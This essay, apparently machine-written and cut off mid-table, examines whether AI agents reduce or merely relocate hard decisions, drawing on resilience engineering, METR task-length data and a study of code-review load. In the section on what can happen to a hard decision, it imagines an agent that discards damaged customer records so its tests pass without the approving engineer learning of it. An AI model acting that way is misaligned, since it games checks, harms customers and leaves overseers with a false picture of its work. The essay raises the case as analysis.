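# Does deploying capable AI agents reduce or relocate the burden of hard decisions?

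## AI agents, hard decisions and how to measure the burden

An AI agent is a computer system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. Organisations use agents to write software, search the web and run office procedures. Much of this work involves difficult decisions. When an agent takes over the work, those decisions may disappear, pass to the agent, or be left to fewer people who have less time for each decision.

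When a data pipeline (a chain of programs in which each one feeds the next) breaks, an engineer without an agent finds the fault, writes and tests the repair, and decides whether to put it into live use. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) includes an example from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, in which Claude diagnoses, repairs and tests the pipeline, then asks an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The engineer does much less of the work but still makes the decision where a mistake does damage, and now makes it without having worked through the code. The engineer may also face several such decisions. The Rundown AI reports that over two thirds of OpenAI's researchers have four or more agents at work at the busiest moment of a typical day.

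The argument that agents relocate hard decisions has three steps. Agents take the routine work first. The organisation then uses the freed time to cut staff or take on more work, and researchers in resilience engineering, the study of how organisations cope with surprise, predict that it will take on more work. The people who remain therefore face more hard decisions per hour than before. Any of these steps could fail in a given workplace, and checking them requires clear definitions of "agent" and "hard decision" and a clear choice of what to count.

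### What counts as an agent

The term "AI agent" has no agreed definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and show that two leading developers still stress different things. OpenAI defines agents by results, as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them by control, as language models that direct their own processes and tool use. Lassiter and Bent treat being an agent as a matter of degree that depends on how far a system acts on its surroundings, learns, works without guidance, pursues goals and stays consistent over time.

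Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) needed a more precise definition of an agent for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, their catalogue of 30 widely used products. They included a product only if it could turn a high-level instruction into at least three tool calls (commands to other programs) by itself, change things on a computer as well as read them, and handle vague instructions and new tasks. It also had to work with some autonomy, which meant doing most tasks independently, but it could still rely on its user for the critical determinations. A product can therefore qualify as an agent even if a person makes every hard decision.

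Staufer and colleagues also use a scale of user roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator steers the system throughout, an approver mostly accepts or rejects what it proposes, and an observer watches. An organisation can change who decides by moving its staff from one role to another, without any change in the software's abilities.

As of December 2026, AI agents can finish some jobs that take a skilled person days. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates tasks by how long they take people. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update found recent models can complete tasks of about one human working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out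 well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents succeed less consistently on the tasks that OpenAI's researchers actually delegate. In October, without human intervention, they finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The Rundown AI, which relays these figures, adds that researchers may simply have become better at choosing what to delegate. Agents also manage only shorter tasks when they must succeed more reliably. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that, at 80% reliability, task lengths estimated from METR's benchmark are 33 times those OpenAI measures on its own work and 41 times those Google measures.

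### What makes a decision hard

Most decisions that agents make or hand off are trivial. A hard decision has serious or irreversible consequences for someone and involves real uncertainty or conflicting goals.

*Operating at the Sharp End* (Cook and Woods, 1994), an analysis of human error in anaesthesia and other risky work, describes a good example of a hard decision. On a weekend in a large hospital, a team of four anaesthesia physicians, three of them still in training, faced five emergency operations in two buildings. Because the hospital was a major trauma centre, the team was also supposed to be able to start a large emergency case at less than ten minutes' notice. Surgeons complained that their patients were becoming more urgent with each delay, and a nurse insisted that one operation go ahead of the others. The anaesthetist in charge assigned everyone, including herself, to the operations.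 For about an hour, while all the operations were running, no one was free to treat a trauma patient, but none arrived.

She was deciding under uncertainty, because she could not know how long each operation would take or whether a trauma case would arrive. Severe trauma came in once or twice a week. Her goals also conflicted. Clearing the waiting cases early would free the team for the late evening, when trauma is more common, but would leave no one in reserve until then. Lives were at stake, and the choice was hard to reverse because an anaesthetist cannot leave a patient mid-operation. She faced several kinds of time pressure and was personally accountable. If a trauma patient had died waiting, reviewers could have called the same choice an error. Cook and Woods attribute this to hindsight, because the right answer seems obvious to anyone who knows the outcome.

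Time pressure and accountability make a hard decision harder, but they do not make an easy one hard. A clerk with ten seconds to choose a font still has an easy decision, unlike a surgeon with a week to choose between two risky operations.

Cook and Woods warned in 1994 that machines which diagnose and plan automatically can put people in a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which they answer for an outcome but lack the authority to take the action they think necessary. One of their examples comes from Hirschhorn's research at a nuclear power plant, where managers demanded word-for-word compliance with written procedures after the Three Mile Island accident. The procedures had gaps and contradictions. Operators were in the wrong if they broke a procedure, even a bad one, or if they followed one that turned out to be inadequate. They coped by working covertly around the rules.

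An organisation that asks its staff how many hard decisions they made last week will probably get too low a number, because people may not count decisions they see as routine. Many people at the hospital regarded that weekend as typical, and the participants thought such scheduling was part of the job.

### Hard for a person and hard for an agent

People and agents find different things difficult, so an agent's arrival does not skim off decisions in order of human difficulty.

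Research mathematics is hard for nearly everyone, but in October 2026 OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal proofs, which a computer can verify line by line. The model could produce these results in large part because such work can be checked. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, which works best where a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. It works less well where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

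The opposite mismatch appears in judgments that professionals make routinely. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), models had to design new tests of AI ability. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the gap is closing. On test design, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 rate as "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below".

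AI agents' results are uneven even within one company's technical work. Agents at OpenAI succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

The time a person needs for a task is also an unreliable guide to how well an agent will do it. METR's best-known measure is the length of task, in human time, that a model completes with 50% probability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed it for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both steps are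 tenfold. If a manager gives the agent the 5-minute cases and keeps the 25-minute ones for staff, the longer cases may be hardly any harder for the agent, even though they take staff five times as long.

Accountability has no clear counterpart for an AI agent. A doctor who refuses a patient the last intensive-care bed has to explain the refusal and live with it. An agent can issue the same refusal as easily as it does a routine task. The patient has just as much to lose either way, so an agent deciding a case easily is poor evidence that the case was easy.

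### What can happen to a hard decision

Deploying an AI agent can have any of several effects on a hard decision that people used to make, and it can also create decisions that nobody faced before.

- It ceases to arise. Cook and Woods describe aircraft that join the queue for take-off after de-icing. The fluid loses its effect as they wait, so in a slow queue the crew must choose between a growing risk of ice and a return for more fluid, which costs them their place. The order of the steps creates the dilemma. An agent that timed the de-icing to fit each departure could remove it.
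- The agent makes it. Claude could deploy its own repair to the pipeline and ask nobody.
- A person inside the organisation gets it. This involves a handover, the passing of a case from the agent to a person. At OpenAI people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Handovers can misfire: Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over.
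- It moves outside the organisation, to patients, customers or suppliers. Suppose a clinic replaces the nurse on its telephone line with an agent that asks callers to choose between "urgent" and "routine". A caller with chest pain now makes the nurse's decision, without the nurse's training.
- A new decision appears. When a machine recommends one diagnosis and the doctor favours another, the doctor has to decide how much evidence is enough to overrule the machine. Cook and Woods give the case of a pulse oximeter, a device that measures oxygen in the blood, with a reading of 80%. The patient may be in danger, or the reading may be false. OpenAI's mathematics created work of this kind as well. The day after the release the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.
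- Nobody notices it. An agent that repairs a pipeline might discard some damaged records so that its tests pass. If those records belong to customers, the agent has made a choice about the customers, and the engineer who approves the repair may never learn of it. People do this too. Flight crews sometimes follow a standard routine without weighing the conflict in it, and Cook and Woods mention several crashes in which crews had accepted too long a delay and ice contributed to the failed take-off.

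Several of these outcomes can occur in a single job. In the pipeline example, the agent decides how to repair the fault, the engineer is left to decide whether to deploy, and nobody notices the discarded records.

An organisation's figures will not clearly show whether an AI agent has reduced the burden of hard decisions or moved it elsewhere. If a clinic counts the hard decisions its nurses make, the count falls by the same amount whether the agent handles callers competently or leaves them to judge their own chest pain. An accurate count has to include the hard decisions now made by people outside the organisation, and someone has to review a sample of the agent's work to find choices it made that nobody saw.

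### Total burden and load per person

Even with an accurate count of hard decisions, we need to distinguish the total burden from the load per person. The total burden is all the hard decisions that people must make in an operation over a given time. The load per person is the number of hard decisions that fall on each person who decides, together with the time available for each decision. An agent can lower the total burden while raising the load per person.

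The number of hard decisions per person is

load per person = V × h × (1 − a) / S

where V is the number of cases, h the share of them that is hard, a the share of the hard cases that the agent settles, and S the number of staff who decide. The top of the fraction, V × h × (1 − a), is the total burden. The word "settles" is strict. A case counts towards a only if nobody has to decide it again. An agent that gets 46% of its cases right does not give a = 0.46 if a person must go through all of them to find out which ones those are.

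A hypothetical office handles 1,000 cases a day. A hundred are hard and take 20 minutes each, and the other 900 take 3 minutes each. The hard cases need 2,000 minutes and the easy ones 2,700. Its 12 staff each work 420 minutes a day, or 5,040 in total, so they are busy 93% of the time (their utilisation), and each makes 8.3 hard decisions a day on average.

An agent now handles all the easy cases and half of the hard ones, and management cuts the staff to three. The total burden halves, from 100 to 50. The three people need 1,000 of their 1,260 minutes, a utilisation of 79%, so by that measure they have an easier day than the twelve had. Yet each makes 16.7 hard decisions, twice as many as before, with no simple cases in between.

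Then volume doubles, as we would expect if organisations use up any new capacity. People face 100 hard decisions a day, as many as before the agent was deployed. Each of the three people has about 33, and the work needs 2,000 minutes, 159% of the 1,260 available.

| | Before the agent | Agent, 3 staff | Agent, 3 staff, double volume | Agent, 6 staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases a day | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
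| Hard decisions left to people (total burden) | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Hard decisions per person | 8.3 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 8.3 |
| Utilisation | 93% | 79% | 159% | 40% |
| Minutes available per hard decision | 23.4 | 25.2 | 12.6 | 50.4 |

The bottom row divides the time left after the easy cases by the number of hard ones. Straight after the staff cut, people have slightly more time for each hard decision (25.2 minutes against 23.4), although those who make the relocation argument usually describe fewer people with less time for each. But each person must now make more of these decisions in a day. Time per decision falls sharply only when the volume grows.

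How many staff would keep the load per person where it was? Write V₀ and S₀ for volume and staff before the agent, and V₁ and S₁ for the same quantities afterwards. If the hard share h stays constant, the load is unchanged when

V₁ × h × (1 − a) / S₁ = V₀ × h / S₀

The h cancels, and the break-even staffing is

S₁ = S₀ × (V₁ / V₀) × (1 − a)

At its old volume, the office would need 12 × 1 × 0.5 = 6 people, as shown in the last column of the table. At double the volume it would need 12, as many as its original staff. For a staff of three to be enough, the agent would have to settle 75% of the hard cases at the old volume and 87.5% at double the volume.

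The same algebra shows when relocation happens. The total burden falls if (V₁ / V₀) × (1 − a) is less than 1, but the load per person falls only if that product is less than S₁ / S₀, the fraction of the staff that remains. In the office with three staff and the old volume, the product is 0.5 and the fraction is 0.25, so there are fewer hard decisions in total but more for each remaining person.

Real offices are more complicated than this example. If deploying the agent creates N new hard decisions, the total burden becomes V × h × (1 − a) + N, and 50 new decisions a day about whether to overrule the agent would cancel the whole reduction. Checking the agent's work also takes time. If the three people spent one minute on each of the 950 cases it handled, their utilisation would rise from 79% to 155%. The cases that still reach a person may also take longer than 20 minutes on average if the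 agent has settled the simpler ones. At 25 minutes, the three would be 99% busy, before any allowance for queues and surges. An agent might also make hard cases quicker, an effect that people who worry about relocation tend to leave out. If it gathered the documents and set out the options, it might cut a hard case from 20 minutes to 12. Each person would still make 16.7 hard decisions, but at 48% utilisation they would have time to think about them.

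The cut from twelve people to three is roughly what a manager who staffs by minutes of work would make. The agent has taken 3,700 of the 4,700 minutes, so the office needs only about two and a half people to keep everyone 93% busy. With the easy cases gone, every working minute goes on hard ones, and a person who is busy for 392 minutes a day, at 20 minutes a case, makes 19.6 hard decisions. That number doesn't depend on V or a. A better agent reduces the number of people needed and more volume increases it, but each person still makes 19.6 hard decisions a day. To get back to 8.3 at the old volume, the manager has to employ six people who are busy for two fifths of the day and defend the rest of their time as spare capacity for surges.

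## The law of stretched systems

Researchers in resilience engineering predict that spare time at work won't last. For example, a manager whose six employees are each busy for two fifths of the day will soon have to explain why the office needs six. David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, helped found the field in the early 2000s after several NASA accidents, including the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, according to Increment's *Dr. David D. Woods*. He told McGrath and Rivera (2025), in *Outmaneuver Complexity*, that the field's question is how to "prepare to be surprised". *Safety III* (2026) disputes the claim of Erik Hollnagel, another leading figure in the field, that safety specialists have mostly worked backwards from accidents. It argues that they have always put prevention first.

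According to the law of stretched systems, organisations soon use any improvement to do more, and do it faster, until they are running at their limit again.

### From a remark to a law

The law began as a remark at a two-day workshop in Chicago in December 1997, where the National Patient Safety Foundation, a new American organisation, brought together some 20 safety researchers and about as many health-care leaders. The participants listed in the workshop report, *A Tale of Two Stories* (Cook and Woods, 1998), include Larry Hirschhorn, the researcher who had described nuclear plant operators working covertly around their procedures. *Characteristics of Patient Safety* (Woods and Cook, 1998), a two-page summary of principles, quotes what he told the workshop: "As soon as there is some improvement, some new technology, we stretch it".

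In a footnote, Woods and Cook explain Hirschhorn's remark more cautiously than he had put it. They write that systems "under resource pressure" move back to the edge of what they can safely do after an improvement. Safety depends on whether the staff can still catch a failure early once the system has become more efficient and more complex.

Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, turned the remark into a general law. Under this law, which covers every system, people exploit each improvement "to achieve a new intensity and tempo of activity". Woods left out the condition about resource pressure, although the next sentence of the paper mentions pressure from "performance and efficiency demands". He credits Hirschhorn and Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who had noted the pattern in 1986.

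The words about intensity and tempo come almost unchanged from Cordesman and Wagner's 1996 military study of the Gulf War. In the passage that Woods quotes, they report that designers meant much of the equipment to ease the burden on operators, reduce their fatigue and simplify their tasks, but that it hardly ever did. Instead, "virtually every advance in ergonomics was exploited to ask personnel to do more", and to do it faster and in more complex ways. Cordesman and Wagner argue that this happens because effective leaders push every advance to the limit, not because the equipment is bad. Their argument implies that a good commander will turn any relief into more work sooner than a poor one.

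The passage is weak support for a law about every system. It gives two analysts' judgement of one war and doesn't compare units that used all their new capacity with units that kept some in reserve. Military commanders, unlike most offices, also face an enemy who will punish them for leaving an advantage unused. Woods comments that the passage could have come from studies of health care or air traffic management, but he had replaced its military terms with general ones, which makes a finding about soldiers look more general than it was.

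### Why spare capacity disappears

Rasmussen's model of risk supplies a mechanism. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) describes an organisation as a point that moves inside three boundaries. Crossing the economic boundary bankrupts the organisation, crossing the workload boundary gives its staff more work than they can manage, and crossing the boundary of acceptable performance results in an accident.

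Managers push the organisation away from bankruptcy by cutting costs and raising output. Staff push it away from overwork by finding ways to do the job with less effort. Both pushes move it towards an accident, and a push in the opposite direction is hard to sustain while nothing is going wrong.

Nobody knows exactly where the accident boundary lies, because only accidents reveal it. Organisations therefore set a working limit some way inside it and treat any step over that limit as a near miss. A painful, well-publicised accident moves the working limit inwards. The limit creeps outwards during a long period without accidents, because each harmless step over it makes the next look more normal.

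Suppose a new technology makes the work safer at its present pace, so the accident boundary moves outwards and the safety margin grows. Managers still want more output and staff still want less effort, so the working limit creeps outwards too, and the organisation follows it until much of the new margin is gone. Cook and Rasmussen wrote of information technology in hospitals that "these gains may be offset by marginal boundary creep". They also warned that such technology ties departments more tightly together, so one disturbance can push the whole operation further than before.

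The model is a diagram with no units on its axes, and Cook and Rasmussen acknowledged that there was little research on where real organisations stand in it. It also doesn't quite predict the outcome expected by people who worry about relocation. One of its two pressures is the staff's wish to avoid overwork, and people who have an AI agent might act on that wish by approving the agent's output unread. This would shrink the safety margin without anyone making more hard decisions than before.

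### A hospital with no free bed

Nuclear engineers say a boiler "goes solid" when it fills completely with water. With no steam left, its behaviour changes suddenly and becomes hard to control. Cook and Rasmussen borrowed the phrase for hospitals with no spare beds.

Their main example is a large American hospital whose ward and intensive care beds had been full for several weeks. Near the end of a routine operation, a nurse rang the recovery room to say that the patient, A, would soon arrive. The recovery room had no space, for a reason that began with a patient on an ordinary ward:

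1. Patient D was ready to go home but was waiting for a relative to collect him, so he still occupied a ward bed.
2. Patient C was well enough to leave intensive care for the ward, but had no bed there while D stayed.
3. Patient B should have gone from surgery straight to intensive care. C was still in the bed, so B went to the recovery room.
4. With B and others filling the recovery room, A had to wait in the operating room, which the surgeons could not use for anyone else.

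In a hospital with a few empty beds, D's late lift home would have mattered to hardly anyone but D.

The hospital stayed in this state for about five weeks. Nurses and administrators began pairing each new surgical patient with someone they expected to go home around when the operation ended. Senior managers joined in moment-to-moment decisions about beds, transfers and when to start operations. In another case that Cook and Rasmussen describe, a team anaesthetised a patient expecting an intensive care bed to come free. The patient in that bed then deteriorated, and the team had to abandon the operation.

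Shortages like these create hard decisions. Clinicians have to choose the patients most likely to do well with less care and free their beds for others. Each unit keeps its sickest patients and moves out the rest, so its average workload rises even if the number of beds stays the same. Some staff hide capacity by overstating how ill their patients are, claiming that an empty bed is still being cleaned, or leaving a patient in intensive care to hold the bed for a later operation. This protects their own unit but prolongs the shortage for the whole hospital.

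Running a hospital at full capacity can also be profitable, because it spreads fixed costs over more patients. Cook and Rasmussen blame the loss of slack on modern management and information systems, which removed inefficiencies that had also served as buffers. Their example shows how a hospital operates without slack, but it is much weaker evidence for what caused the loss. They give no occupancy figures from before and after a new technology, and a bad flu season could have filled the same beds.

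### The argument and its premises

Applied to AI agents, the argument runs as follows:

1. The agent increases what the organisation can do.
2. Someone has both the power and a reason to use the extra capacity.
3. There is demand for more of the organisation's work.
4. The new work uses up the slack.
5. With less slack, every surprise costs more.

**Does capacity rise?** An agent adds capacity if people can check its work in less time than they would need to do it themselves. Checking is often much quicker. In the previous section's hypothetical office, the agent cuts people's work from 4,700 minutes a day to 1,950, even if they spend a minute checking each case it handles. The premise that capacity rises is therefore fairly safe where agents are reliable enough for quick checks.

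The premise is most plausible when the person who decides how to use the saved time does not have to do the extra work. In the Gulf War, commanders set the pace, and they had an enemy to beat. Hospital managers have fixed costs to cover. A self-employed bookkeeper, by contrast, can leave the invoices to an agent and go home at three. Rules such as limits on pilots' duty hours sometimes prevent managers from using all the time that a technology frees.

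How an organisation uses the capacity an agent frees depends partly on demand. A hospital with a waiting list can treat more patients. If an agent halves the work of a payroll office, management can't double the output, because the number of payslips depends on the number of employees, but it can halve the staff and keep the rest as busy as before. Counter-Errorism's *Episode 15*, a summary of a 2025 interview with Woods, covers both possibilities. It reports that leaders rarely use a new capability to build a buffer, and that executives are eager to use AI to justify cutting staff. Staff cuts don't fit well with a law about organisations doing more, but they remove slack just as surely. Agents can also create demand. Surfing Complexity's *Life comes at you fast* discusses availability problems at GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and concludes that large language models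 are more likely to increase the risk of saturation than to reduce it.

Slack can survive if an organisation protects it. After the Columbia accident, NASA created a reserve of its most experienced experts from many disciplines, who spend part of their time on problems elsewhere in the agency. In the interview with McGrath and Rivera, Woods compared it to a military commander's reserve, which must consist of strong units to be useful. About two decades later it was still running. When a spacewalk nearly killed an astronaut, members of the reserve discovered that nobody had properly checked the procedure for ending a spacewalk early. But NASA built this reserve only after seven astronauts had died. An organisation can also easily use up its reserve, as the anaesthesia team in the previous section did when it put everyone to work on a busy weekend.

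**Do surprises cost more?** Suppose a unit can handle 100 cases a day, and a computer failure leaves it with a backlog of 50. If 80 new cases arrive on a normal day, the unit has room for 20 extra and clears the backlog in two and a half days. If 95 arrive, it needs 10 days, and if 99 arrive, it needs 50. In general,

days to clear a backlog = B / (C × (1 − u))

where B is the backlog, C the number of cases the unit can handle in a day, and u the share of that capacity that normal demand takes up. Going from 95% to 99% of capacity adds about 4% to the unit's output and makes its recovery five times as long.

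The formula assumes that the unit has to do all its work immediately. A hospital full of heart attack patients has no room for a surge, but one full of hip replacement patients can postpone the next week's operations and will soon have beds. Work that can wait is a kind of reserve, so an organisation that uses its new capacity for such work has given up less of its ability to handle a surge than its utilisation suggests.

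Organisations can also drop procedures. Woods described to McGrath and Rivera an accident that burned just under 500 people. One hospital's pharmacy, which would normally have taken three to four hours to process orders by computer, sent supplies to the emergency room at once and did the paperwork afterwards. That worked until the hospital needed more supplies from outside and found that all the other hospitals were looking for the same things. Surprises do the most damage when an organisation has filled its time with work that cannot wait and its neighbours have done the same.

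### The Jevons paradox and other relatives

Several better-known effects also make improvements seem to vanish.

| Effect | What improves | What happens next | Who causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of stretched systems | An organisation's capacity | It does more, faster, until the slack is gone | Managers under pressure |
| Jevons paradox | Efficiency in using a resource | Total use of the resource rises | Buyers who respond to a lower cost |
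| Induced demand | Supply, such as road space | New users fill it | The users |
| Parkinson's law | The time available for a task | The task takes longer, with no extra output | The people doing the task |
| Risk compensation | Protection from harm | People take less care | The people it protects |

The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheap steam power found so many new uses. Whether this happens depends on how strongly demand responds to cost. Suppose an engine becomes e times as efficient and the cost of steam power falls in proportion. If demand has elasticity ε, people buy e^ε times as much power. Each unit of power needs only 1/e as much coal, so coal use changes by a factor of

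e^ε / e = e^(ε − 1)

Coal use rises with efficiency only if ε is greater than 1. When efficiency doubles, coal use rises by 41% if ε is 1.5 and falls by 29% if ε is 0.5.

By the corresponding test in the previous section, the total burden of hard decisions rises only if (V₁ / V₀) × (1 − a) exceeds 1. The law of stretched systems can hold even when the Jevons paradox does not. Suppose an agent halves the staff time that each case takes, volume rises by half, and management cuts a quarter of the staff. Total staff time falls by 25%, so the Jevons paradox does not occur, but the remaining staff are as busy as before and each handles twice as many cases.

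The other effects differ mainly in who responds. A wider motorway fills up because drivers come for the faster road, not because a manager has decided to push harder. Parkinson's law, C. Northcote Parkinson's 1955 joke that work expands to fill the time available, predicts busy staff and unchanged output, so output figures can be used to distinguish it from stretching. Risk compensation is closer to Rasmussen's model. A driver who trusts better brakes and follows the next car more closely also uses a safety gain to go faster, but the driver has chosen that risk, while a nurse in a full hospital did not choose how full it would be.

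### Objections to the law

The law may be impossible to disprove, because it doesn't specify how soon an organisation must use its new capacity or how to measure that capacity. If a team has spare time, a defender can say that management hasn't filled it yet. Woods calls such statements "law-like" and writes that designers may ignore them but cannot avoid the consequences. That description doesn't specify what would count as a failed prediction.

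A fair test of the law would need a deadline and a measure. Researchers could choose organisations with unmet demand and tight budgets, record how busy the staff are and how quickly they clear a backlog, and then give each organisation an agent that demonstrably saves time. The law would be wrong about organisations of this kind if, two years later, most had kept the same staff and hours but people were clearly less busy and backlogs cleared faster. The studies of AI and workload in the next section come closest to such a test.

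The claim about "every system" is false if taken literally, since a fire station keeps a crew waiting for calls. The version in the 1998 footnote, about systems under resource pressure, is more defensible. It describes a tendency, and the strength of that tendency is an empirical question.

Another objection is that the extra output may be worth the strain. Cook and Woods describe how surgeons adopted keyhole gallbladder removal, in which they operate through a few small cuts while watching a video picture. Patients recovered faster, spent less time in hospital and had less pain, and demand was intense. But bile duct injuries became more frequent and more severe. Surgeons also had to make a hard decision they had not faced before, which was whether to carry on when the picture is unclear or switch to open surgery and give up the benefits. Even so, many patients gained, and it would be odd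 to call the change a failure because it left surgeons with harder judgements.

Resilience engineers reply that the gains are easier to see than the losses. Extra patients appear in the hospital's accounts, while a thinner safety margin may not show until someone is hurt. In the interview with McGrath and Rivera, Woods therefore urged organisations to work out when to sacrifice production for safety. The difficulty of seeing the losses is a good reason to measure the margin and choose it deliberately, but it doesn't tell us how large the margin should be. A hospital that turned patients away to keep beds empty would also harm people.

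The most important objection for AI agents is that the law describes the capacity of a whole operation, not the load on each person. In the same hypothetical office, with all 12 original staff, the agent handles the easy cases and half of the hard ones, which leaves people 50 hard decisions a day. Management then doubles the volume by adding only easy cases, all of which the agent handles. The office now does twice as much as before, perhaps at the limit of its computing budget, but each person makes 4.2 hard decisions a day, half as many as before the agent came.

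So the law supports the relocation argument only if the new work includes hard cases and those cases increase faster than the combined capacity of the agent and the staff to settle them. That may well be common, but showing it requires separate evidence.

Some automation removes a decision without passing it to anyone else. Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they have passed out in a tight turn or lost track of which way is up. In 2014 the US Air Force began to equip its F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. A computer compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, the computer rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control. In 2016 the system saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness over Arizona. It acts only at the last moment, so that it doesn't interfere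 with pilots who are flying low on purpose.

The computer works under favourable conditions. No pilot wants to hit the ground, so there are no conflicting goals to resolve. The computer can measure almost everything it needs, and the right response is nearly always the same. Few of the decisions it takes over were therefore hard, and an unconscious pilot was not making any. An agent that issues refunds under a clear rule works under similar conditions, unlike one that chooses who gets the last intensive care bed. An air force might still use the added safety to fly lower and more demanding missions, as the law predicts. Pilots would then have new risks to judge, but the computer would still pull the aircraft up.

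### Woods in 2025: is messiness conserved?

In the slides *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) applies these ideas to AI agents. He warns that software agents will misbehave as people delegate more authority to them, and that the consequences will grow with the agents' capabilities. He explained to McGrath and Rivera that when a new technology brings a real capability, people take advantage of it and their operations grow, which brings kinds of complexity that nobody designed for. He called the present boom the second "AI gold rush", after the one in the early 1980s when he started his career, and said it was in many ways "the same story". The comparison is hard to accept as a judgement of the technology, since nothing in the 1980s could complete a week of skilled work by itself. But his account of growth and complexity doesn't depend on it, and more capable agents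 allow more growth.

Woods also makes a stronger claim in the slides, that messiness is "conserved" when people make changes meant to improve a system. He lists nine forms of it, the "Messy 9": congestion, cascades, conflict, saturation, lag, friction, tempos, surprises and tangles. If messiness were conserved as energy is, an agent could move difficulty around but never reduce it, and there would be no need to study individual workplaces to find out whether it had.

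The law of stretched systems doesn't imply that the amount of trouble stays the same. An organisation can run at its limit both before and after an improvement and have much less trouble afterwards. The assumptions of Woods's wider theory don't imply it either. Surfing Complexity's *There is no escape from the adaptive universe* (2020) gives these assumptions as finite resources and constant change. They only make it likely that some trouble will always remain.

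In support, the slides name two mathematical ideas and mention "more theorems", but give no derivation. The "no free lunch" theorems show that, averaged over all possible problems, no search method does better than any other. But real organisations don't face all possible problems equally often, so a hospital improves overall if it gets better at treating broken hips and worse at treating a disease nobody has.

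The other idea, "robust yet fragile", is that a system tuned to withstand the disturbances its designers expected can become very sensitive to those they did not expect. It is associated with the work of Carlson and Doyle. *The Paradox of Highly Optimized Tolerance* presents their theory as an alternative to accounts of complexity drawn from statistical physics. This fragility is a real danger for an organisation that relies on agents, but the trade-off can still leave people better off.

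Control theory does have a result that deserves the word "conserved", although the slides don't mention it. Bode's sensitivity integral applies to simple feedback systems such as a basic autopilot. Let |S(ω)| be the factor by which the autopilot shrinks or magnifies a disturbance of frequency ω. If the aircraft is stable without the autopilot, and its response fades fast enough at high frequencies, then

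∫₀^∞ ln |S(ω)| dω = 0

The logarithm is negative where the autopilot damps a disturbance and positive where it magnifies one, so damping at some frequencies requires magnification at others. Engineers can still make real gains by shifting the magnification to frequencies where gusts are rare. If the aircraft is unstable without its autopilot, the integral is positive, and engineers can reduce it by building a more stable aircraft.

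Woods also summarises a study of 18 aviation incidents and accidents, in which automated systems sometimes overrode crews who were trying to fix a problem, hid one another's faults, or sped up events. The study is good evidence that automation creates new trouble, but it can't show that automation creates as much trouble as it removes, because flights on which automation prevented an incident would not be in the sample.

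The Messy 9 also has no common unit. To claim that the total is unchanged, we would have to know how many minutes of lag equal one conflict between departments. Anyone who thinks the burden is conserved would also have to name an equal trouble that F-16 pilots acquired when a computer began steering their planes away from the ground.

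## Whether time saved by AI is turned into more work

People who save time with AI may produce more, work longer or more intensely, or face more hard decisions, and any of these can happen without the others. The law of stretched systems predicts more output and fuller workdays. The relocation argument also requires that each person face more hard decisions, which researchers have hardly measured.

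The best evidence comes from software, because programmers' tools record so much of what they do.

### A company that ordered twice the output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

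The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase did not come from splitting the work into smaller pieces.

To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, relative to colleagues whose use did not change in the same months. In simplified form, their model is

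ln(pull requests) = developer + month + β₁ × (uses AI) + β₂ × ln(1 + AI-written lines so far)

The "developer" term accounts for whatever stays constant about a person, and the "month" term accounts for whatever affected the whole company at once. Starting to use AI raised output by about 12%, and output rose further as people used it more. By April 2026 the two AI terms added up to 0.38, so AI use had multiplied output by e^0.38, or 1.46. The rest of the doubling came from a rise in early 2026 among both users and non-users, and the data aren't enough to determine how much of that rise AI caused. Two stricter methods gave smaller estimates for the effect of starting to use AI, one of which was not statistically significant.

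Someone had to review all these changes. The company's total volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people acting as reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. He and colleagues conclude that the load per reviewer doubled. That figure divides all pull requests by all reviewers, though, and the company was also sending more and more changes to AI reviewers. Combining the growth in volume with the reported shares gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests in early 2025:

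| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
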